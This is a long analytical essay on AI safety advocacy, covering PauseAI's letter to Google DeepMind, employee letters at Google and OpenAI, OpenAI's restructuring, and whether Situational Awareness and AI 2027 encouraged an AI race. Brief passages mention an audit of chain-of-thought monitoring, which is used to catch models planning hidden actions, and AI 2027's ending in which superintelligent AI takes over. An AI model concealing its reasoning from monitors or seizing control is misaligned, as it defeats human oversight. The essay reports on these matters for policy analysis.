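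According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on April 3 that the company had not published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, because it considered the release "experimental". On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics complained Google had broken its promises. Google did not answer the reporters' questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined the model.

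Google published a model card on April 16 and added on April 28 that outside testers had been involved, without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out on August 29. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their members of parliament asking them to sign. Sixty British politicians from several parties signed at first, and the letter now lists 63. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models, and to name the outside testers for each release and say when they tested it.

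Google DeepMind replied through the press the same day, telling TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". The letter and journalists' questions had therefore led Google to disclose information that it had not given Fortune in April and that the signatories had specifically asked for.

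Google conceded nothing else in its statement. It did not define deployment, give a timetable for future reports, name the other testers, or say when the AI Security Institute had tested the model. The test date matters because Google had promised to assess risks before deployment, and a test in May would have come too late.

The letter cannot have caused the other changes, which happened months earlier, but press criticism in April may have. Google released the model card a week after Nolan and Kahn's article. But it released a new "preview" version of the model at the same time, which fits its explanation that experimental versions did not need a model card. That explanation accounts less well for the April 28 addition, which came 12 days after the model card and covered one of the points journalists had been asking about.

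Other companies besides Google also disclosed less than their critics expected. Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was similarly brief, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google DeepMind was a natural target for British politicians because it is based in London. A campaign like this can get a response from the company that is easiest to embarrass while companies with similar or worse records escape attention.

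### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, applied similar pressure to all the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. It rated each one on a public web page, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, and announced its findings in a press release that RCN America (2025) reposted on February 20, ten days after the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the group's director, called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and said it was time for every signatory to follow through.

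The group also praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive AI, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy. This praise makes its criticism of other companies more believable.

None of the companies is known to have replied to the tracker or published a framework because of it. Several had met the deadline before the press release, so the release did not prompt them, though they may have expected someone to check. Publicity probably matters least to signatories like the eight that still had not published a framework in December 2025.

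### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Two activists turned to a more drastic form of pressure, the hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter began his outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on September 1, 2025, taking only electrolytes and vitamins. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and repair the harm already done, The SF Standard (2025) reported.

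A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. In a statement reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), he said he was there to support Reichstadter and accused both companies of racing to build ever more powerful AI.

Neither Anthropic nor Google is known to have agreed to stop or slow anything, and by early December Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. Reichstadter asked for far more than PauseAI had. Anthropic would have had to give up its business plan to satisfy him, while Google could satisfy part of PauseAI's letter with one sentence to a reporter.

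When a critic doubted that the hunger strike would do any good, Trazzi replied that he was fairly confident it would prove worthwhile and offered to discuss it again later in the year. He later released a documentary as his answer. In the post announcing it, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he cited coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and support from employees inside DeepMind. The coverage is easy to confirm, but the employees' support could matter more because they are hard to replace. Trazzi does not say in the post how many supported him or whether any of them did anything at work as a result, and employees who sympathize with a hunger striker may still continue to train models.

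### Whether disclosure makes AI safer

These campaigns mostly obtained information, and critics can reasonably ask whether that makes anyone safer. Graders have to rely largely on documents, so a company can often raise its score by assigning someone to write better ones. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. IBM's high transparency score of 95 reveals little about the systems that worry campaigners most, because IBM does not train the most capable models.

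Companies also disclosed the least about risks and safeguards, where disclosure would have been most useful. In the 2025 transparency index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Such tests help to sell the models. Only four published the results of risk tests when they released a model, and three gave evidence of how well their safeguards worked. None published enough for outsiders to repeat the safeguard tests.

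Outsiders need some disclosure before they can check a company's conduct. PauseAI could show that Google's model card was late because Google had dated both the model and the card. Once Google had named the AI Security Institute, a British government body, as a tester, members of parliament could ask the institute what it had found and when. Disclosure can also affect law. Wan and colleagues say that the first transparency index influenced the European Union's transparency requirements for AI models, which companies cannot drop as easily as a voluntary report.

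*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had disclosed about chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. People can read this text to catch a model planning something it shouldn't, but only if it reflects what the model is really doing. The audit used the companies' own safety reports and research, including reports of a notable decline in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra this way. Outsiders would have struggled to discover that decline on their own.

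Relying on published documents also limited the audit. Anthropic defined some measurements differently from the other companies, which made comparison difficult. The audit's scores were partly subjective because the auditors defined only the top and bottom of their five-point scale. The auditors recommended repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies or with an independent organization that has deeper access than the public does.

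## Letters from employees and former employees, 2018 to 2025

Graders and activists have to work mostly from what companies publish, while employees can see much of what they don't. Employees also have two other advantages over outside campaigners. A company may struggle to replace a skilled researcher, as Belfield argued, and a resignation on principle tends to make the news.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it depends heavily on its staff. In a 2025 letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, it wrote that competitors were offering lucrative packages to the best researchers. It also quoted former employees who had called its nonprofit structure "critical" to attracting and keeping talent. Because OpenAI uses its mission to recruit, it has reason to worry when employees accuse it of abandoning that mission.

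Staff do not always use this power for safety. Nearly all OpenAI employees backed Altman against the board in November 2023. Critics later attributed this to the employees' financial stakes, a claim OpenAI called outrageous. Whatever their motives, employees who own shares in their company stand to lose money if their actions damage it.

Employees and former employees made demands in three well-known public letters before the larger employee letter of July 2026 about the pace of AI development.

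### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI to analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven. The employees who protested objected to military use of their work, not to the dangers of advanced AI. The case is still relevant because it is old enough to show how long a concession lasts.

Gizmodo revealed Google's Maven contract in March 2018. Google said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reported. More than 3,100 employees signed a letter to Pichai, according to The New York Times. *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives a higher count. The signers asked Google to cancel Maven and to enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By mid-May,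 about a dozen employees were resigning in protest, according to Fortune (2018).

On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff at a meeting that the company would let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019 (Bloomberg, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). The employees had asked Google to cancel Maven, but the company would work on it for another nine months. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google also did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts.

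The staff protest is the most likely cause of Google's decision to abandon Project Maven when the contract ended. Greene reportedly told employees that the backlash was the reason, although The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018) took this secondhand from Gizmodo. Google had a commercial reason to keep the contract, which was part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government. Bad publicity probably also contributed, but much of it was about the protest itself.

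The effect on Maven is less clear. Google was one of several subcontractors, and ECS Federal was the main contractor, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. The Pentagon could therefore continue without Google.

Google then published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The pledge was narrower than the ban on warfare technology that employees had wanted, but it applied to more than one contract. Google removed it from its website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The pledge had lasted more than six years, over twice as long as Anthropic's pledge to pause.

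In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the total later reached about a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The contract states that nobody should use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the contract did not require the Pentagon to respect those limits.

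Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened technology workers. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organizing harder. Some employees did not know about the new letter. Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused.

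Staff pressure still had some effect at OpenAI, whose own Pentagon deal that year led to employee dissent, boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The threat of losing customers may have influenced him as much as the staff did.

Google probably gave way to its employees in 2018 because it feared losing people it needed. No one outside the company could enforce its weapons pledge, so Google could drop the pledge once employees had less leverage.

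### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

On May 17, 2024, Vox reported on an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it forbade them to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

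OpenAI backed down within a week. Altman apologized on May 18 and said the agreement would change. On May 22 he and other executives answered employees' questions at a meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the wording from its standard exit contract and was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticize it. It also told them that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

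The Vox report and the staff's reaction to it probably caused the change. Someone with access to the agreement, most likely a former employee, must have shown it to Vox. If so, insiders did bring about the change, but by leaking a document.

On June 4, 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had confirmed the changes 12 days earlier, so the letter cannot have caused them. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously, so they evidently still saw some risk in speaking openly.

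The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they have to disclose. They said that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments supervise them effectively. They considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to adopt four principles, some of which overlapped with what OpenAI had already done.

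| Principle | What OpenAI had done before the letter |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no use of equity to punish it | Dropped the ban from its standard exit contract, released most former staff and promised to leave vested equity alone |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization | Set up a whistleblower hotline after the 2023 board crisis |
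| A culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, including in public, while protecting trade secrets | Removed one obstacle by dropping the ban on criticism |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Nothing in the May changes, which dealt with criticism and not with confidential information |

OpenAI therefore adopted most of the first principle before the signatories published it. Its hotline fully met the second principle only if it was verifiably anonymous and reached regulators and an independent body as well as the company.

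Outsiders have a harder time establishing which principles companies adopted afterward, because they seldom see employment contracts and internal rules. A published whistleblowing policy may cover only some of what the signatories wanted. Even a company that now follows all four principles might have adopted them because of a new law or the Vox scandal rather than the letter.

Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, cited the letter when they wrote to Altman that summer. They quoted it as saying that the signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but those words do not appear in the letter. In September, William Saunders, a signatory who had resigned from OpenAI, attached the letter to his Senate testimony (Saunders, 2024). He said he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves, and he supported an independent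 oversight body and mandatory transparency.

### Not For Private Gain and OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees wrote to officials who might be able to block the company's planned restructuring. Since 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

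The coalition Not For Private Gain (2025) sent its letter on April 17 to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who both had authority over OpenAI as a charity. More than 30 people signed, including Hinton and Russell. Fortune counted nine former OpenAI employees among them, and the Associated Press counted ten.

The signatories asked the attorneys general to demand an explanation from OpenAI, stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. They argued that the attorneys general could enforce a charity's duty to the public, but that only shareholders could sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. Shareholders would have little financial reason to sue.

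On May 5, OpenAI announced that it would keep the nonprofit in control but drop the caps on investors' profits. A week later, the coalition sent the attorneys general a follow-up letter pointing out that "control" might mean little, because even directors chosen by the nonprofit would by default have to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. The coalition asked for a legal duty to put the mission first and for the nonprofit to have the power to fire directors.

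The attorneys general agreed on October 28 not to object to the restructuring, after securing 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the original plan. All six safeguards in the table below existed under the old structure.

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
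| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | No | Partly, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |
| Capped profits for investors | Reportedly dropped | Dropped |
| A board with a majority of independent directors | Not mentioned | Required |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing and help a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Not mentioned | Kept as a principle, but not in the company's founding legal document |

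OpenAI's nonprofit also received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion. More importantly for safety, its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. The coalition still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's mission, but called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan.

### How much the attorneys general contributed

The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit. OpenAI could ignore an open letter, but not officials who could take it to court. Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, six months before the letter, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta's investigation lasted about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), so it also began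 well before the letter.

Jennings's office says that OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. The attorneys general have an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI (2025) gave a similar account, saying it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both offices. It did not mention its former employees.

A separate group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had also petitioned Bonta on April 9, and may have been among the civic leaders OpenAI meant. In a Fortune opinion piece, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), another advocate claimed credit for California's involvement.

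Musk may have unintentionally contributed to OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by him. OpenAI may therefore have been planning some form of nonprofit control two months before the letter. Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring. Altman denied that the lawsuit had influenced the decision, but Fortune (2025) plainly doubted his denial.

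The coalition may have had more influence on the details. In May it asked that the new company's certificate of incorporation include a duty to the mission, and by October the certificate contained one, limited to safety and security. The nonprofit also got the power to fire directors. But Jennings had hired her own lawyers and financial advisers, and says she focused on the mission and nonprofit control from the start. Drafts of the agreement from before and after the May letter would help show whether the coalition changed it.

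### Whether OpenAI has followed the agreement

The committee chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Its requests for more information had delayed other models. This is rare evidence of a safety body affecting when a company releases its models. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that nobody has disclosed when or why the committee asked for the delays. Because the committee existed before the restructuring, the attorneys general may have preserved a power it was already using.

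The coalition also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff to help its part-time members. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported earlier that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

OpenAI has met at least one easily checked requirement, which gave it a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. In *OpenAI Report Card*, advocates called this the bare minimum, because nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards.

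Both states have since used their legal powers against OpenAI over cybersecurity failures. Delaware subpoenaed the company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), and California sued it on November 16, 2026. The California suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta could therefore have brought such a case without the restructuring agreement, so the suit does not yet show how strictly he will enforce the concessions.

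### Specific, checkable and enforceable demands

| Letter | How specific the demand was | How easily outsiders could check compliance | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | One contract, plus a broad ban on warfare technology | Easily for the contract, less so for the ban | Only Google, under pressure from staff |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Four principles for all advanced AI companies | With difficulty, except where former staff could share their contracts | Only the companies, unless a law already applied |
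| Not For Private Gain, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control, with six named safeguards | Easily for board seats and public filings, less so for safety decisions | Two attorneys general |

Google's employees had the most success with their simplest demand, which concerned a contract with a known end date. Anyone could see whether the company had renewed it, whereas people can disagree about what counts as warfare technology. The Right to Warn signatories addressed a whole industry and set no deadline, so no single company had to respond. Not For Private Gain made the most complicated demand and still won much of it, because OpenAI had to satisfy the officials who received the letter.

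Concessions backed by legal power should also last longer, but it is too early to tell whether they do. The terms of OpenAI's restructuring are about a year old, and Google's unenforceable weapons pledge lasted more than six years. Employees at other companies may find the approach hard to copy. The attorneys general had unusual power over OpenAI because it was a charity that wanted to restructure, whereas Google has never been a charity.

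## Warnings read as reasons to race: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Campaigners used letters, scorecards and pledges to ask developers for specific actions. Publicity about the dangers of AI also reached investors, officials and engineers whom campaigners hadn't asked to do anything, and critics think it made some of them keener to build the technology. If so, the warnings backfired with far more people than the founders of a few companies.

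### Two ways a warning could speed up AI

The simpler mechanism is advertising. A warning that a machine could overpower humanity implies that the machine would be extraordinarily capable, and an investor may remember only the capability. Some critics go further and treat the warnings as marketing. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the public declarations about AI as battles between factions, some of which are motivated by potential revenue. The artist and scholar Grba (2025) argues that speculation about superintelligence drives industry practice and fuels corporate rhetoric. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* adds that such talk draws attention and resources away from people harmed by existing systems.

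The marketing charge is partly about motives, which are hard to establish and matter less than effects. Bostrom had no AI product to sell, but his warnings could have worked as an advertisement. A real sales pitch can also fail to convince. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official came to believe that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

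Altman's story also illustrates the second mechanism, rivalry, in which a warning about who might build AI first gives listeners a reason to build it sooner. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* connects recent versions of this argument to Bostrom's view that the first project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage".

People who want their own side to build AI first often cite safety and freedom. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments could use the best models to automate repression. If that is right, slowing down alone is not clearly the cautious choice for a democracy.

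### The safety case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, made the best-known argument of this kind. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for allegedly sharing confidential information, an accusation he disputes. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page series of essays he published that June, argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027.

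Situational Awareness estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together, these gains come to about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Once AI could do AI research, the essay expected hundreds of millions of copies to make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

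Aschenbrenner thought researchers could learn to control the resulting systems but had not yet done so, and that failure could easily be catastrophic. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that developers might need to delay for six months at a critical moment to make sure a system was safe. He argued that this would be feasible only if no rival was close behind. A country two years ahead could wait six months and still lead by 18 months, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind.

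*Situational Awareness* dismissed hopes for a safety treaty as "fanciful", because any country that broke it might gain a permanent advantage within months. It therefore urged the United States to protect its AI companies from spies, greatly expand its electricity supply and stay well ahead of China. It predicted that the government would run its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Readers who finished Situational Awareness wanting America to race had understood it correctly. Aschenbrenner shared the safety movement's fears and thanked several of its leading figures, including Karnofsky, but he advised America to win the race. The essay is therefore a better example of someone using the movement's ideas to argue for speed than of a warning that people misread.

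Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where he infers that the United States must move faster to keep its lead. Moving faster widens the lead only if China does not speed up as well. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare that AI knowledge leaks so easily, through copying and reverse engineering, that racing ahead often accelerates competitors. Aschenbrenner agreed that this knowledge leaks easily and thought China could trivially infiltrate American labs. By his own reasoning, faster research would add little to the lead until the labs improved their security.

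*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. For example, a government that expects permanent defeat has a strong reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner also considered a close race extremely dangerous, but thought a large lead was safer than relying on an agreement.

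### The fund that followed

Within weeks of publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner had an investment fund with the same name and thesis. Son (2026) reports in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that Aschenbrenner raised $225 million from investors including Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund made very large profits until July 2026, when falling chip stocks forced it to sell most of its public holdings at a discount.

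Son puts the fund's peak at $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* says only that it had managed more than $20 billion. The fund had borrowed heavily, so the two figures may differ in how they count borrowed money. By November it held just over $10 billion, about half of it in Anthropic.

The fund is the clearest sign that writing about AI's power and dangers attracted money, but much of that money may have done little to speed up AI. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company, although higher share prices can help companies raise money. Goldman (2026) reported that the fund bet mainly on electricity and computing capacity, and less on the companies that build models. The fund's stake in Anthropic directly helped the company only to the extent that the fund bought newly issued shares.

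The amounts are also small for this industry. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, cited an estimate that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 (Chan). Even if the fund's entire $5 billion stake in Anthropic had been new money, it would have been less than 1% of that.

### Who acted on the essay

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that when he read *Situational Awareness*, he expected a general or national security official to read it and conclude that it required action. Five months after Aschenbrenner published the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Aschenbrenner had predicted something close to this, but there is no public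 evidence that the commission got the idea from him, and Altman had been using the Manhattan Project comparison since at least 2015.

People who write for policymakers have read the essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security problems such a program would face, cites it alongside the commission's recommendations. But a citation can show that a writer found a text useful, not that it changed the writer's mind.

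No frontier AI company is known to have changed its plans because of the essay. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, so executives there probably knew most of the argument already. Amodei proposed a similar strategy later that year, in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to chips. He credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government.

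Officials also did not follow the essay as a plan. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which compares his forecasts with what happened, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For instance, he expected the US government to become more protective, but it loosened controls on chip exports. The government wanted to beat China but did not take many of the precautions that he thought would make winning safe.

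### AI 2027 and its most powerful reader

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and Right to Warn signatory, published *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. It is a fictional account of the next few years, in which American developers feel they must keep building more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. It has two endings, which Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* unsympathetically summarizes as science fiction. Safety measures lead to AI that benefits people enormously in "Slowdown", while superintelligent machines take over in "Race".

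Kokotajlo said on the Lawfare podcast that *AI 2027* was a forecast of only one of many possible futures. He was predicting a race, not recommending one, so anyone who took the scenario as encouragement to race would have reversed its message. This makes it a better test of whether warnings backfire than Aschenbrenner's essay.

The most powerful known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. Kokotajlo discussed the scenario with the columnist Ross Douthat on a New York Times podcast (Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Six days later the podcast released an interview with Vance, who said he had read the scenario (Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might keep going.

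Pessimists could point out that Vance still saw a pause mainly as a chance for China to get ahead, even after reading a warning about racing. But he did not need Kokotajlo to suggest that concern, because American officials had worried about Chinese technology for years. Optimists could be pleased that a vice president was willing to discuss a pause at all. Asking Vance the same question before he read the scenario would have made it easier to choose between these readings.

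The Trump administration's policy did not visibly change after *AI 2027*. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, had "Winning the Race" in its title. The scenario did not start the administration's push to race, because Trump had already revoked his predecessor's AI order in January and replaced it with a directive to sustain American dominance in AI, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Vance later said he sensed "spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices (Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026)), but he was uneasy about personified AI and particular uses of it, a different worry from the one in *AI 2027*.

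### Research on race rhetoric

In 2018 the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, explains that people who think they are racing see ethical considerations as obstacles and become less likely to take technical precautions or cooperate with other groups.

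Ó hÉigeartaigh, now a professor at Cambridge, has since argued that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a race with China to build superintelligence (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke write that Chinese leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and that there are no signs of a major Manhattan Project-style investment in it. They say the government mainly wants businesses to adopt AI. They think the real race to AGI is between American companies, which cite China to justify it.

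This evidence shows what China's government has said more clearly than what it might do. Governments can hide military projects, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A shortage of advanced chips may also explain some of China's restraint. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would compete in earnest only once its leaders recognized what AGI would mean for their power.

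Whether safety campaigns are to blame for the race rhetoric depends partly on who used it and when. The Transformer article, based on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces American fears of losing the race back to the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan. Mark Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition in Senate testimony in 2018. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website claiming that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

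Many of these people were trying to defeat safety rules, and they could want to beat China without fearing superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration he worked for still promised to win the race, by which it mainly meant getting the world to use American technology. This is fairly good evidence that the race rhetoric would have flourished without safety warnings.

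The safety movement had more influence on the Biden administration. Open Philanthropy funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where some of the people behind the October 2022 limits on chip exports to China had worked. Some officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. But they used this idea mostly to slow China, and it is less clear that the idea made American companies move faster. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder, which makes its criticism more believable.

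There is little direct evidence of how race rhetoric affects people trying to restrain AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that talk of a race in one country could weaken safety advocates in another.

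### What safety researchers said about their own field

Some people within the movement also say that it helped start a race. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for the research organization FAR.AI and asked what big mistakes their field had made. McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* reports that five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

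Three of the 17 also said the field was too close to these companies. Another, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT gave the public and policymakers experience with AI.

The interviewees said less about publicity. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, thought that creating hype about AI was one of the field's big mistakes. According to McLean, some researchers, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had kept findings secret partly because they feared encouraging investment in AGI.

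People who criticize their own field usually have little reason to exaggerate the harm it has done, but safety researchers may overestimate how much their field has mattered, for better or worse. McLean did not choose a representative sample and could not interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several interviewees criticized. He also did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other 12 did not necessarily disagree with the five who regretted the companies' existence.

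### What ChatGPT leaves for the warnings to explain

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts chip exports to China |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Early 2023 | Microsoft commits $10 billion to OpenAI, and Nadella says "a race starts today" |
| March and May 2023 | Campaigners publish the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk |
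| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027* |

The rush to invest began before any of the four warnings in the table. Aschenbrenner described Google as having woken up after ChatGPT made OpenAI look far ahead. In June 2024 he wrote that companies were already scrambling for every available power contract, and that over the previous year people in San Francisco had gone from discussing $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones.

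After ChatGPT, companies could also see that people would pay for AI, and they had competitors to worry about. That is enough to explain most of the spending, so the warnings probably account for little of it. But the warnings may have influenced how some investors interpreted ChatGPT. An investor familiar with arguments about superintelligence might have seen it as a step toward AGI rather than a better search engine. The case that warnings served as advertising for AGI is stronger for the years before 2022, when companies pursuing it had few paying customers and few backers.

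### Data that could tell the explanations apart

Internal investment papers from 2023 and 2024 would be the most useful evidence. They could show whether boards approved data centers for the revenue from customers already waiting for computing power. If the papers instead relied on forecasts of superintelligence or cited Aschenbrenner, the warnings would seem to have had more influence. Drafts of the US-China commission's report could show whether its members had the idea of a national AGI project before June 2024.

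Share prices are less promising as evidence of the essay's effect. Researchers could check whether power and chip companies' shares jumped when the essay came out, but the essay spread over weeks while other news was also moving the market.

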